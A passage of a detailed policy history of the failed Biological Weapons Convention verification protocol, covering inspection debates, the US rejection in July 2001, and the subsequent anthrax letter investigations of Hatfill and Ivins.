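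Zelicoff drew a discouraging lesson from Iraq. UNSCOM's inspectors had greater powers than any arms inspectors before them, yet each of its heads regretted that the inspections had not revealed the full extent of the programme. Rosenberg emphasised that the inspectors quickly saw when a site did not match its stated purpose and worked out what to ask next, but she acknowledged that hard proof was more difficult to obtain. These accounts are compatible, because inspections in Iraq produced well-founded suspicion long before they produced an admission, and even after the admission the picture was incomplete.

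Iraq is weaker evidence for the visits in the draft protocol than for inspections in general. The UN teams returned repeatedly, and in 1994 they visited over eighty sites to record equipment with both civilian and military uses. They also had information from outside the plants about purchases. Four visitors with two days, no samples and no right to insist on access would have had much less evidence. If, as in the German trials, they had not checked quantities, they would have missed the kind of clue that exposed Al Hakam.

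Yang, a microbiologist at China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, had a more encouraging experience during his three months on one of UNSCOM's monitoring teams in 1998. He found that talking to staff about their work was among the most useful methods, and that inspectors took samples sparingly. This suggests that the ban on sampling would have weakened the protocol's visits less than one might expect. Yang accepted that advance notice would make an inspector's job harder, but he argued that Iraq had also had plenty of time to hide evidence and the inspectors still found enough to force an admission.

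Yang also saw how innocent sites come under suspicion. Some vials in Iraqi freezers had the wrong catalogue number or no paperwork. Inspectors who had never worked in a laboratory tended to find this sinister, while those with laboratory experience knew that a few errors among hundreds of vials are normal. Talking with staff could usually clear up the mistake. He concluded that experienced inspectors can tell whether a site's activities match its stated purpose. His team's visits mostly confirmed earlier findings and turned up no significant misconduct, so they show more about how inspectors avoid false suspicion than about how they detect violations. Zelicoff's account is a reason not to rely too much on expertise, since the American mock teams were supposed to include industrial and laboratory scientists and still had doubts after their visits.

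### Why most suspicions would be mistaken

A calculation shows why false suspicion matters so much. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 sites, exactly one of which conceals a weapons programme. A visit arouses suspicion half the time at the guilty site, which would just meet Zelicoff's standard, and 5 per cent of the time at an innocent one. These numbers are illustrative, because the trials did not establish the real rates.

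On average, the visits would produce half a correct suspicion (1 × 0.5) and about 50 mistaken ones (999 × 0.05 = 49.95). The chance that any particular suspicion is correct is therefore

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 49.95) ≈ 0.01, or about 1 per cent.

A critic would take this to mean that 99 of every 100 suspicious findings would involve innocent laboratories. Mahley warned that unfounded allegations could harm a firm even if it later refuted them, and could misdirect the world's attention. Pearson and colleagues answered that the chemical inspections had raised similar fears in the United States, none of which had come true.

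A supporter of visits can use the same figures. A visit that aroused suspicion would raise the chance that a site was the guilty one from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. Intelligence services could concentrate on about 50 sites instead of 1,000, although half the time the guilty site would not be among them. A reassuring visit would change the odds much less, lowering the chance that a site was guilty from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,900.

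Which reading is more persuasive depends on what happens after a suspicious finding. If governments quietly make further inquiries, a tenfold improvement is valuable and most false alarms do little harm. If every odd finding becomes a public accusation, false alarms could discredit the whole system.

The result also depends much more on the false alarms than on the rate of detection:

| Guilty site arouses suspicion | Innocent site arouses suspicion | Suspicious findings per 1,000 visits | Chance that a suspicion is correct |
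|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | about 50 | 1% |
| 100% | 5% | about 51 | 2% |
| 50% | 0.5% | about 5 or 6 | 9% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise the value of a suspicious finding about ninefold, while perfect detection would only double it. Inspectors who understand ordinary laboratory mistakes could therefore make a large difference by raising fewer false alarms.

The draft would have allowed at most 90 random visits a year, not 1,000. Spread evenly over the same sites, 90 visits would produce between four and five false suspicions a year and a 4.5 per cent chance of a correct one. A correct suspicion would take about 22 years on average.

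### What the industry experts proposed

The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, asked people with inside knowledge of such facilities whether better inspections were possible. Smithson, who directed its work on chemical and biological weapons, consulted 35 specialists from drug and biotechnology companies, universities, research institutes and defense contractors, along with veterans of earlier inspections. The resulting report, *House of Cards*, came out in May 2001.

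Smithson told the Senate subcommittee that the experts thought the draft contained most of the right tools, including interviews, document review and sampling. They objected to how little time and staff the visitors would have. Steven Projan, a research director at the drug company Wyeth-Ayerst, said a team of four could not see even every bathroom at his site in the two days allowed. The experts all agreed that inspections had to distinguish compliant sites from noncompliant ones and must not leave every site in doubt. Those from industry and universities believed this was possible if the negotiators made substantial technical changes.

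Smithson therefore agreed with the American decision to reject the draft but disagreed with the claim that no inspection system could work. The Stimson Center's *The Pivotal Importance of a Technically Sound BWC Monitoring Protocol*, a summary of the report, urges governments to test inspection methods thoroughly before concluding a protocol. It warns that unreliable monitoring could weaken the ban on biological weapons.

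A later group of industry experts worked out how such tests might be done. *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), from CSIS, another Washington institute, sets out a plan for five-day inspections. Inspectors would tour the site, read its records, interview staff and compare their answers. They would automatically take one sample, of a finished product, and companies could black out confidential information unrelated to the treaty. The experts thought highly skilled inspectors should be able to tell a legitimate plant from a cover for weapons work.

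The group recognized that monitoring would be difficult. Will Carpenter, who had represented the American chemical industry in the chemical treaty negotiations, estimated that the chemical treaty would be 10 to 100 times as hard to monitor as the nuclear treaty, and the biological treaty 100 to 1,000 times as hard. The group offered its plan as a hypothesis and wanted to test it at American companies, starting with manufacturing plants because development laboratories would be harder to judge.

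In 1999, Congress passed a law requiring the US government to hold trials at industrial, government and academic sites and to analyse the results. CSIS found that neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration had complied. By 2004, officials had been calling the Convention unverifiable for years without holding the trials.

### Whether visits could deter without detecting

The strongest argument for visits did not depend on catching a violator. Dando and Whitby credit Douglas MacEachin with setting out the reasons for what they call the traditional approach, which combines declarations with routine and challenge inspections. MacEachin was a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA and had also led the agency's arms control staff.

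In a 1998 article that Rosenberg summarises, MacEachin considered the problem from the violator's side. A government that wanted biological weapons would ideally use a commercial plant as cover, because it could then buy equipment and materials openly. If it had to declare the plant, visiting inspectors might learn enough to become suspicious, so it would move the work to a secret site. There it would lose its cover story, and any sign of activity could lead to surveillance and a demand for an investigation.

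Lacey described the same move and drew the opposite conclusion. He thought violators could remove any risk from visits by working at undeclared sites. They would avoid the visits that way, but MacEachin's point was that leaving the commercial plant creates other problems. Leonard named one when he told the hearing that a secretive government always has to worry about defectors. Losing commercial cover would badly hurt a large programme, which needs many people and purchases, but might make little difference to one that fits into a small building.

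Leonard also thought that governments tend to exaggerate what the United States can find out, so even weak inspections might frighten them. He guessed that a government planning to cheat would stay out of the protocol, and Pearson and colleagues expected the same. Staying out might attract suspicion, but this argument also supports much of Mahley's position, because if the likely violators never join, inspectors will spend their time in countries that have nothing to hide.

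There is no direct evidence on how strong the deterrent would have been. Pearson and colleagues rated the deterrent effect of investigations as high, random visits as good and declarations as moderate, but these ratings were their own judgments, unsupported by trial results.

Steinbruner and colleagues took a position between the two camps. They saw little chance that the protocol would detect a deliberate violation by a government that was competent at hiding it, but they thought the measures would limit how large such a violation could safely become. They also saw a danger that visits and exempted sites would create new suspicion among states that were obeying the Convention but distrusted one another. They called whether the draft would do more good than harm "an uncomfortably close question", and supported it on the condition that its transparency rules became stronger fairly soon.

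## Why the United States rejected the draft in July 2001

American officials doubted that violations could be detected under the draft. They also feared that it would expose biodefense and drug company secrets and weaken export controls, and they had been arguing about the secrets and export controls since the talks began.

### Six years without a settled policy

In public, the Clinton administration backed the protocol. Clinton told the UN General Assembly in 1996 that the negotiators should aim to finish by 1998. In a July 1998 working paper, the United States and 28 other states called for declarations, visits, investigations and a small permanent organisation. Pearson and colleagues collected these statements to show that Washington had endorsed the approach it later rejected.

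US agencies disagreed. According to Ward, one camp wanted to adapt the chemical weapons treaty's system, with broad declarations, random visits to check them and a large organisation. The other thought the comparison with chemical weapons was misleading and wanted limited declarations, a small organisation and strong investigations. American policy started close to the second approach and drifted towards a mixture of the two. By 2000 the United States accepted random visits, provided they were meant to increase transparency and not to confirm declarations. The European Union kept pressing for the first approach, partly because it hoped that the officials in Washington who favoured it would win.

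Mahley, who distrusted the protocol, and Rosenberg, who wanted it, both blamed a lack of attention from the top. In the hearing record of the House Committee on Government Reform, Mahley said that the departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy had interests at risk. He argued that no agency gives up such an interest unless someone senior can show what the country gains in return, and that nobody senior had done so under Clinton. Rosenberg described midlevel officials as virtually deadlocked while the president called for progress. Zelicoff had gone further in June, telling Congress that a few National Security Council staff broke agreements between agencies and tried to impose a chemical-style protocol. Asked about this in July, Mahley called it Zelicoff's perception and did not endorse it.

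The deadlock was visible in Geneva, where the United States submitted few working papers. Pearson and colleagues counted some 16 American papers among more than 450, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. Mahley said in July 2001 that other delegations had heard the American objections repeatedly for six years. He may well have raised them in speeches, but the American papers hardly mention them. Most of the papers propose wording for investigations, clarification visits and biodefense declarations, as if the government expected to join the system.

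### The review and the silence

The Bush administration began reviewing its policy on the protocol in February 2001, according to Brugger's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*. Mahley chaired the review. Rosenberg writes that Mahley had also proposed it, and that negotiators in Geneva regarded him as an opponent of the protocol.

In May, *The New York Times* reported that the review team had found 38 problems with the draft and recommended rejecting it. According to *US Jeopardises BWC Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001), the newspaper also reported that the team had unanimously concluded that the draft would not prevent cheating and that nobody could fix this before the Review Conference in November. A senior State Department official later gave the number of problems as 37, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.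 Outsiders could not judge the list because the government kept the review classified and explained its objections only in general terms.

The session of 23 April to 11 May was the first chance to negotiate on Tóth's compromise, but the American delegation said little. An official in Geneva told Brugger that China and some other countries were reluctant to commit to the text without knowing what the United States would do. Tóth went to Washington on 22 May, where officials promised to work with him on a strategy once they had finished the review. The European Union's foreign ministers said in June that the draft had brought agreement within reach. On 26 June, the Russian foreign ministry said that adopting a protocol that year was realistic.

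On 10 July Mahley was still telling Congress that the administration wanted to preserve the process. He believed that a protocol with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits was possible in principle, but that other countries' aims made it unlikely that anyone could negotiate one. At the same hearing Leonard, the former ambassador, said there were good ideas for other measures, but warned that if the United States offered them as a substitute for the protocol, it would kill them "dead as a dodo".

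### The statement of 25 July

The Ad Hoc Group's next session opened on 23 July. Over the first two days, speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported the composite text as the basis for adopting a protocol before November. Two more countries backed the protocol on the morning of 25 July. Then Mahley announced that the United States could not support the text, "even with changes".

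He said more drafting would not help because many of the difficulties lay in the approach itself. This objection went further than the review's reported finding, which concerned what negotiators could fix by November. It also ruled out returning to the rolling text, which he said had the same structure and many of the same faults.

Afterwards, Mahley told reporters that the United States had rejected "this protocol", but that "a protocol" might be useful if it were radically different. Asked whether the United States wanted a protocol at all, he called the question hypothetical. According to the transcript, International Information Programs' *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he suggested codes of ethics, a stronger Australia Group and better resistance to disease. He declined to give details, partly because other countries might block a good idea if it seemed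 to come from the United States.

Reporters also brought up the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which the administration had rejected earlier that year. Mahley denied that the two decisions were part of a larger scheme and said he had made the same points about the biological protocol under Clinton. Rosenberg had already said the administration was motivated by an ideological belief that arms treaties harm the United States because they cannot provide perfect security. Ideology may have made rejection easier, but the objections predated the administration.

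Colin Powell, the secretary of state, claimed that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons at Clinton's National Security Council, replied in *The Christian Science Monitor* that it would have "embraced" the protocol. Neither was neutral. The Clinton administration had shared many of the Bush administration's worries, but it had responded by asking for changes to the text and continuing to negotiate.

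Mahley said that parts of the draft violated conditions the United States needed for Senate approval. He did not elaborate, saying that delegates already knew which parts he meant. He granted that other countries could in theory abuse some of these conditions. Pearson and colleagues answered that the executive branch had itself been reluctant to involve the Senate during the talks. They traced this reluctance to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate had approved only after the executive accepted 28 conditions. Their criticism may be fair, but the treaty would still have needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate.

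### Biodefense secrets

The United States had the largest biodefense programme that any participant had described, so Mahley argued that it had the most to lose. In written testimony that appears in International Information Programs' *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), he warned that detailed declarations could reveal American weaknesses to a terrorist or a hostile state.

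When a congressman pressed him at the hearing, Mahley gave an example. One declaration would identify a site as a biodefense facility, and another would show which listed agents it worked with. An enemy who combined the two could infer which agents the United States was preparing to defend against and choose a different one. Mahley could not think of another example on the spot, and he acknowledged that the negotiators had already removed some of the most obvious traps.

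Pearson and colleagues replied that Article 13 of the draft protected every state's right to research and develop defences, in the same words as the chemical treaty. This misses the point, because Mahley was worried about keeping the work secret. They argued more convincingly that the draft did not require anyone to reveal vulnerabilities, that other countries with biodefence programmes did not share the American fear, and that the United States already published more about its programme than any other country. An enemy would therefore have learned less from a declaration than Mahley implied, at least about the unclassified part of the programme.

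Mahley also complained that the exemptions would let a violator hide significant work at undeclared sites, while declarations broad enough to prevent this would expose too much American work. This is a real dilemma, but the United States had itself argued that only the larger biodefense facilities should be declared in detail, and Tóth had written that limit into the draft.

Six weeks after the rejection, on 4 September, *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, summarises what the government said about them:

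- Clear Vision: the CIA feared that a biological bomb of Soviet design was on sale abroad. After trying and failing to buy one, it made its own model and tested how effectively the design spread its contents.
- Bacchus: the Defense Department built a small production plant in Nevada from commercial parts. It wanted to learn how easily others could do the same and whether such a plant would give itself away. The department said that the plant had made only harmless substitutes for real agents.
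- Jefferson: the department planned to produce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had reportedly developed, in order to test the American vaccine against it. It had not yet done so.

The White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, said the work fully complied with the Convention. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called this reading a "gross misrepresentation" of the treaty. The model bomb was the hardest project to defend. Article I allows agents for protective purposes, but its ban on weapons has no such exception and covers any device designed to use agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The government's best answer was that a model built for study was not designed for hostile use, and intelligence officials stressed that the model had no fuse. Leonard thought an arguable breach would matter little unless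 some government had other reasons to make an issue of it.

Few governments objected, at least in public. The European Union had not formally discussed the reports when Brugger wrote, and European states that had strongly supported the protocol stayed silent. One European official told him that the United States would have been the first to accuse another country of wrongdoing if that country had done such work. The official added that other countries could now more easily pass off their own projects as biodefense.

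An editorial in the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2001) argued that routine government declarations of the location and general nature of such biodefense work under a protocol would have reassured other states. The same facts did damage when they were leaked. The draft would at least have required a summary of the biodefense programme's aims and research, though not necessarily an account of each project.

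Victoria Clarke, the Defense Department's spokeswoman, denied that the projects' secrecy was connected to the rejection of the draft. She then said the draft's main problem was that it would make biodefense very hard to do. The disclosures confirm that the US government had sensitive work to protect, but there is no direct evidence that these three projects influenced the decision.

### Company secrets

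Mahley worried about what visitors to a company might infer as well as what they might see. A plant's capacity can reveal how large a market its owner expects, and the layout of its equipment can reveal how the firm makes its production efficient. A company could refuse to show such things, but many refusals might look suspicious and invite false accusations, which it might be able to refute only by giving up secrets. The American drug industry had similar concerns. It did not think that visits not prompted by an accusation were worth the risk to its secrets and reputation, and it wanted the right to limit access during every kind of visit.

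The draft did a lot to meet these concerns. It banned sampling and gave the host control over access. Rosenberg adds that most pharmaceutical plants would not have had to be declared, and that declarations would not have required confidential information. The whole United States would have received at most seven random visits a year, which Pearson and colleagues compared with the 22,000 inspections that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carried out annually. The comparison shows that visits would have taken up little of the industry's time, but it is weaker evidence about secrecy, since FDA inspectors work for the American government. Rosenberg's parallel is closer, because countries that import American medicines already sent their own inspectors to the plants.

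International inspectors had already visited American companies and military sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Mahley told Congress in September 2000 that the United States had lost no sensitive information as a result. He was confident then that biology could be protected equally well by the time a protocol was in place. Ten months later, he called the risk unacceptable without saying what had changed.

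Other officials misdescribed the draft. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, told CNN on 28 July that it would let Libyan and Iraqi inspectors into American drug companies. In fact, only the protocol organisation's international staff would have made the visits. Mahley had corrected a similar mistake by the subcommittee's chairman less than three weeks earlier.

The companies probably did not decide the matter. Mahley denied that they had, and Rosenberg, his critic, also gave them a secondary role. In her view, officials encouraged the industry's complaints and used them to cover their own concerns. She noted that European drug companies, many of them part of the same multinationals, had helped their governments to shape policies that favoured the protocol. Mahley told the July hearing that exempting pharmaceutical companies would probably make little difference, although he personally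 opposed it. If he was right, an exemption could have removed much of this objection with little loss, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that no change would help.

Rosenberg's more serious charge was that the United States had weakened the draft and then rejected it as weak. She held Washington responsible for the ban on sampling during visits, for the host's control over access, and for softening the purpose of random visits from confirming that declarations were accurate to increasing confidence that they were consistent. In 2001 the United States also opposed requiring declarations from production plants other than vaccine makers. Its allies had accepted many of these demands to keep its support, and the visible split made it harder for the Western Group to bargain with the other blocs.

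Mahley's position is defensible despite this charge. A government may think that weak inspections achieve nothing and that strong ones are too burdensome. But on that view, no protocol of this general kind could have satisfied the United States, and its allies might reasonably have expected the United States to say so before they spent six years making concessions.

His complaint about investigations is harder to defend. On 25 July he criticised countries that wanted to restrict inquiries into disease outbreaks. But according to Pearson and colleagues, the United States had itself proposed in February that field investigators could examine only areas outside buildings, and that the host could refuse a sample.

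### Export controls

Mahley called export controls a "lightning rod" for disagreement about what the protocol was for. The United States saw the talks as a negotiation about security, while some developing countries also wanted easier access to technology. He said the United States would not give up existing tools against the spread of weapons, above all the Australia Group, in exchange for a new one.

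The draft did not require it to. Article 7 would have required every state to review its own rules, which might even have spread export controls to countries that had none. The provisions were so mild that Mahley told the House hearing that sections A to D "largely reflect Western values" and that the United States could support an article containing only those sections.

Mahley objected to section E of Article 7, under which the first conference to review the protocol would have considered a ban on exporting biological materials to countries outside it, and could have adopted the ban by a two-thirds majority. He thought this would violate Article X of the Convention, which promises peaceful exchange to all its members, including those that stayed out of the protocol. His specific complaint about Article 7 was therefore that it might one day restrict trade too much, not that it would destroy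 export controls. Leonard, who supported the draft, agreed that the section should change.

Mahley also worried that ambiguities elsewhere in the text might let other countries revive demands that the West had defeated in Article 7. In his July statement, he quoted a delegation that wanted all parallel export-control regimes dissolved once the protocol took effect. Pearson and colleagues objected that this was another country's wish and not part of the draft. They were right about the text, but the talks were not over, and Mahley could reasonably fear that the final bargain would be worse. That fear was a reason to refuse further concessions on exports, but it did not show that the existing draft would have damaged the Australia Group.

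### Would the talks have failed anyway?

Ward argues that the American decision only hastened a failure that was already certain. In his view, the Western states would have had to choose between accepting a protocol that damaged the Convention and walking away. He had left the American delegation shortly before Tóth issued the composite text.

His strongest evidence is Russia's conduct in the negotiations. Russia had wanted definitions and threshold quantities, but the composite text offered only the Convention's own wording and reports in broad ranges. Russia had also tried to limit investigations. At first it wanted authorisation to come only from the UN Security Council, where it has a veto. Later it proposed a long review process that would have barred evidence from defectors. In the spring of 2001 it demanded that investigations of suspicious outbreaks be removed from the text, and China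 joined in that demand.

The Non-Aligned states demanded much more than help with infectious disease. Ward describes proposals that would have required richer states to help pay for laboratories and vaccine plants in developing countries. Under another proposal, requests for assistance visits would have counted against the year's allotment of random visits, possibly until none were left.

The proposals on exports would have changed Western practice most. They would have required an exporting state to license a sale once the buyer's government promised peaceful use. If the exporting state refused, the buyer could have appealed to a panel of experts, whose majority decision would bind both sides. To win, the exporter would have had to show that the buyer was violating the Convention, which could mean revealing intelligence sources. The proposals would also have required the Australia Group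 to disband.

Tóth left out these export proposals, and their supporters protested. In early May, nine states, including China, India, Iran, Mexico and Pakistan, restated the demand for legally binding export guidelines. On 4 May, a group that included China, Pakistan and Iran said in a joint statement that wide differences remained on definitions, clarification visits, voting on investigations, exports and other matters, and called for an immediate return to the rolling text. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse any investigation on grounds of national security, which would have made investigations voluntary in practice. Pakistan, India, China and Iran also wanted compulsory consultations before any investigation.

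This shows that there was no consensus in May, but not that one was impossible. Ward himself points out that in both the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban talks, a chairman's compromise became the main basis of the final treaty, although China and some Non-Aligned states attacked it and won further concessions. He thought the resistance to the biological weapons draft was broader and more intense. But when India blocked the test ban treaty in Geneva in 1996, the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. A determined majority that included the major powers could find ways to overcome one or two opponents.

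In *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision*, Rissanen (2001) reported from Geneva that several critics had softened their position by July. Iran said it was ready for businesslike negotiations and that the American statement had interrupted an emerging consensus to discuss the composite text thoroughly. Mexico, one of the nine states that had pressed for export guidelines in May, said there was overwhelming support for finishing the protocol on the basis of Tóth's text. Russia urged the group not to waste six years of work. Ward does not mention the July endorsements, which Pearson and colleagues treat as proof that a protocol was within reach.

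Support for the draft among other states was weaker than their endorsements suggested. Everyone expected the American rejection by then, and some observers told Rissanen that a few states had endorsed the text only to "score cheap points". China and India made no individual comment on the American decision. Agreeing to negotiate on a text is also much easier than accepting its contents. Iran, for example, had just asked for the references to commercial secrets to be deleted. Australia, which supported the draft, reminded the others that the fate of the talks depended on much more than the American position, citing countries that had never shown any urgency and others that wanted weaker compliance rules or an end to export controls.

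The United States was also partly responsible for the deadlock that Ward describes. He accepts that a government so divided could not lead, and that earlier arms control negotiations had depended on American leadership. As an example of such leadership, Leonard told Congress that when George H. W. Bush wanted a chemical weapons treaty, he went to Geneva, sat next to the American ambassador and told the conference so. Leonard thought that a similar commitment in 2001 would have forced the opponents of export controls to give way or stay out for the time being. This is also a guess, but the American delegation hardly spoke that spring, so the failures of those months are poor evidence of what an active delegation could have achieved.

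Nobody can establish whether a deal was possible, because the United States withdrew its support before Russia, China, Iran and Pakistan had to choose between the compromise and no protocol at all. Ward therefore goes too far in writing "inevitably", and the Bradford authors are too confident that success was close. But the main American reasons for rejecting the draft did not depend on whether a deal was possible. Mahley objected to the basic approach of declarations and visits, and he would still have objected if every other country had accepted Tóth's text as it stood.

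### The last weeks in Geneva

Criticism of the decision was fairly mild, except from Cuba and Iran. Press reports had led the delegations to expect that the United States would reject the draft, but its refusal to continue negotiating on it was more of a shock. The European Union said that it did not share the American conclusion and looked forward to the promised alternatives. Several diplomats privately doubted that these would ever appear. Mahley said that the United States intended to have proposals ready by November.

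Most countries saw no point in finishing a protocol without the United States, so the group spent the rest of the session on a report about its work since 1996. An official in Geneva told Whitehair and Brugger that the delegations agreed on most of the report, including that the group's mandate remained valid. They could not agree on whether to blame the United States, even indirectly, for the collapse of the talks. The session ended on 17 August without a report, and the group had no further meetings planned before the Review Conference opened in November.

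## The anthrax letters and the search for their sender

Someone dropped the first anthrax letters into a street mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, a month after the Geneva session ended. The official account is the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Two letters, one to the NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw and one to the *New York Post*, were postmarked 18 September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington. Two more, to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy, were postmarked 9 October. At least one other envelope probably went to American Media, a tabloid publisher in Florida, but nobody found it. The four recovered envelopes held photocopied notes dated "09-11-01" with the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great".

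### The toll

*Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) reports 22 cases. Eleven patients, including all five who died, had inhaled spores, and the other eleven had skin infections. Robert Stevens, a photo editor at American Media, died on 5 October. Thomas Morris and Joseph Curseen, who worked at the Brentwood postal centre in Washington, died on 21 and 22 October.

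The last two victims had no known contact with the letters. Kathy Nguyen worked in a New York hospital, and Ottilie Lundgren was a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. Both may have caught anthrax from other mail that had picked up spores in the mail system. One such envelope went through a sorting machine 15 seconds after a letter to one of the senators, then went to an address four miles from Lundgren's home.

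Nine people fell ill before a laboratory identified anthrax in Stevens on 3 October. Doctors had mistaken some of the skin infections for spider bites. Health officials then expected infections where someone opened a letter, and did not foresee that sealed envelopes would infect postal workers. Twelve of the 22 patients were mail handlers. Nobody in Daschle's office became ill after an aide opened the letter there on 15 October, almost certainly because the staff received antibiotics quickly.

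About 32,000 people started preventive antibiotics, and health officials recommended the full 60-day course to roughly 10,300 of them. Spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and commercial mailrooms, along with seven of the 26 buildings that officials tested on Capitol Hill. The Postal Service could not reopen Brentwood until December 2003, or the Trenton centre in New Jersey until March 2005. The Environmental Protection Agency paid $27 million to clean the Capitol Hill buildings, which does not include the cost of cleaning the two postal centres.

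### From al-Qaeda to an American laboratory

The letters looked to many people like al-Qaeda's work because they came so soon after 11 September. On 23 October, Ross (2001) reported for the government's news service, in *Anthrax Found at Off-Site White House Mail Facility*, that officials suspected international terrorism but had no hard evidence.

The case against Iraq was also circumstantial. The Los Angeles Times' *Answers in Anthrax Probe Only Yield More Questions*, from 20 October, described Iraq's past weapons programme and a reported meeting between one of the hijackers and an Iraqi intelligence agent. Richard Spertzel, who had led the UN's biological inspectors in Iraq, told the newspaper that Iraq could certainly have produced the material, but he did not know whether it had. Two administration officials said they had seen no link. An American sender would mean a criminal investigation,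 while a finding that Iraq was responsible could open a new front in the war.

Within a week, on 26 October, the Washington Post's *Anthrax from within?* (2001) reported that top FBI and CIA officials now thought extremists in the United States had probably sent the letters, although President Bush and others had publicly suspected Osama bin Laden. The officials had little evidence. FBI behavioural scientists believed that the writer had not grown up speaking English, while a former head of counterterrorism at the CIA was sure that the writer had.

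Tom Ridge, the director of homeland security, said publicly on 7 November that investigators had not ruled out either a domestic or a foreign source, according to a CNN transcript (2001). Two days later, the FBI's *Amerithrax Press Briefing* (2001) described the likely sender as a man who avoided confrontation, had some scientific background or interest, and might work in a laboratory. The Washington Post's *FBI anthrax profilers see a loner* (2001) reported that officials also said he probably had no connection to the 11 September attacks.

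The bacteria were a better clue. All the letters contained the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and sent to the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, a biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of the strain, so the sender had almost certainly obtained it from a laboratory. The Army institute had shared it with other laboratories. Investigators eventually identified 15 American and three foreign laboratories that held the strain before the attacks, so the source was probably American but could have been foreign.

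By 4 December, in the third week of the Review Conference, investigators were questioning people from the weapons programme that Nixon had ended. They increasingly suspected one of its former members, according to *FBI fears 'inside job' on anthrax attacks* (Gumbel, 2001). On 7 December, the United States asked to end the protocol talks. On 17 December, the president's spokesman, Ari Fleischer, said that the evidence was "increasingly looking like it was a domestic source" (*Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer*, 2001). *Anthrax source likely from U.S* (Cox News Service and Associated Press) connected his remark with a newspaper report that the anthrax in the Senate letters genetically matched the Army's stocks. Fleischer warned that the source of the anthrax and the person who mailed it need not be connected.

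During the Review Conference, American policymakers had no solid evidence of a foreign sponsor. They increasingly suspected an insider but had no suspect they could name. The FBI continued to pursue foreign leads on six continents for years. It found nothing to link al-Qaeda to the letters, although al-Qaeda was trying to acquire biological weapons at the time.

### Steven Hatfill

In August 2002 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, publicly called Steven Hatfill a "person of interest" (ABC News, *DOJ Settles Hatfill Suit for $5.8 Million*, 2008). Hatfill had worked at the Army institute from 1997 to 1999. Eight people had given his name to the FBI in the first four months of the investigation. He had given presentations about anthrax attacks by mail, and in 2001 he had filled several prescriptions for Cipro, then the only drug approved for inhaled anthrax.

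All of this had innocent explanations. Biodefense specialists commonly used such scenarios in training, and Hatfill was taking the drug for a lingering sinus and bronchial infection. The FBI finally excluded him because he never had access to the rooms that held the batch of spores it came to regard as the source.

In June 2008, six years after Ashcroft's statement, the government agreed to pay Hatfill and his lawyers $2.825 million, plus $150,000 a year for Hatfill, to settle his lawsuit over its disclosures about him. It admitted no violation of the law, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Brian Roehrkasse, Director of Public Affairs* (2008). In *Leaks, Focus on Single Suspect Undercut Anthrax Probe*, Willman (2008) reports that investigators told him leaks and an early fixation on one man had damaged the case. The Department of Justice maintains that its team of about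 30 had enough people to pursue other suspects at the same time.

### The case against Bruce Ivins

In 2007 genetic tests led the FBI to a flask of spores labelled RMR-1029 at the Army institute. Bruce Ivins, a researcher who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years, had created the batch and looked after it. Two other American laboratories had received small amounts from it. Investigators looked into everyone who might have had access to the spores at the three laboratories and concluded that only Ivins could have sent the letters.

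The prosecutors' evidence against Ivins was circumstantial. He had spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night and at weekends just before each mailing, and could not explain why. His vaccine programme was in trouble before the attacks and recovered after them. Post offices around his home town had sold envelopes from the same batch as the sender's. The mailbox in Princeton stood outside a building used by a student sorority that Ivins admitted he had been obsessed with since college. In 2002 he had given the FBI samples from his flask that prosecutors considered suspect.

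Some of this, like the sorority, has more to do with Ivins than with the crime. The physical evidence from the letters did not identify anyone. The envelopes had no fingerprints or hair, and fibres from the tape matched nothing investigators collected in their searches. They also compared the notes with 1,014 sets of copies from photocopiers in or near laboratories that held the strain and found no match.

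Ivins died on 29 July 2008 after an overdose, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. No court tested the evidence. The Department of Justice closed the case on 19 February 2010, concluding in *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* that he had acted alone.

### What the scientific reviews found

The link to the flask depended on rare mutations. Some of the bacteria in the letters differed genetically from the rest, and scientists developed tests for four of these differences. FBI contractors used the tests on samples of the Ames strain that the FBI had already collected from laboratories. If the combination of all four is rare enough, a culture that has it probably shares a history with the bacteria in the letters. According to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, prosecutors presented the match between the flask and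 the letters as their smoking gun.

In 2008 the FBI asked for an outside review of the science. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) confirmed that the letters contained the Ames strain and that it had not been genetically engineered. But the committee concluded that the available science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. The committee also found that the Department of Justice had overstated the support for its view that one of Ivins's disputed samples came from a different source.

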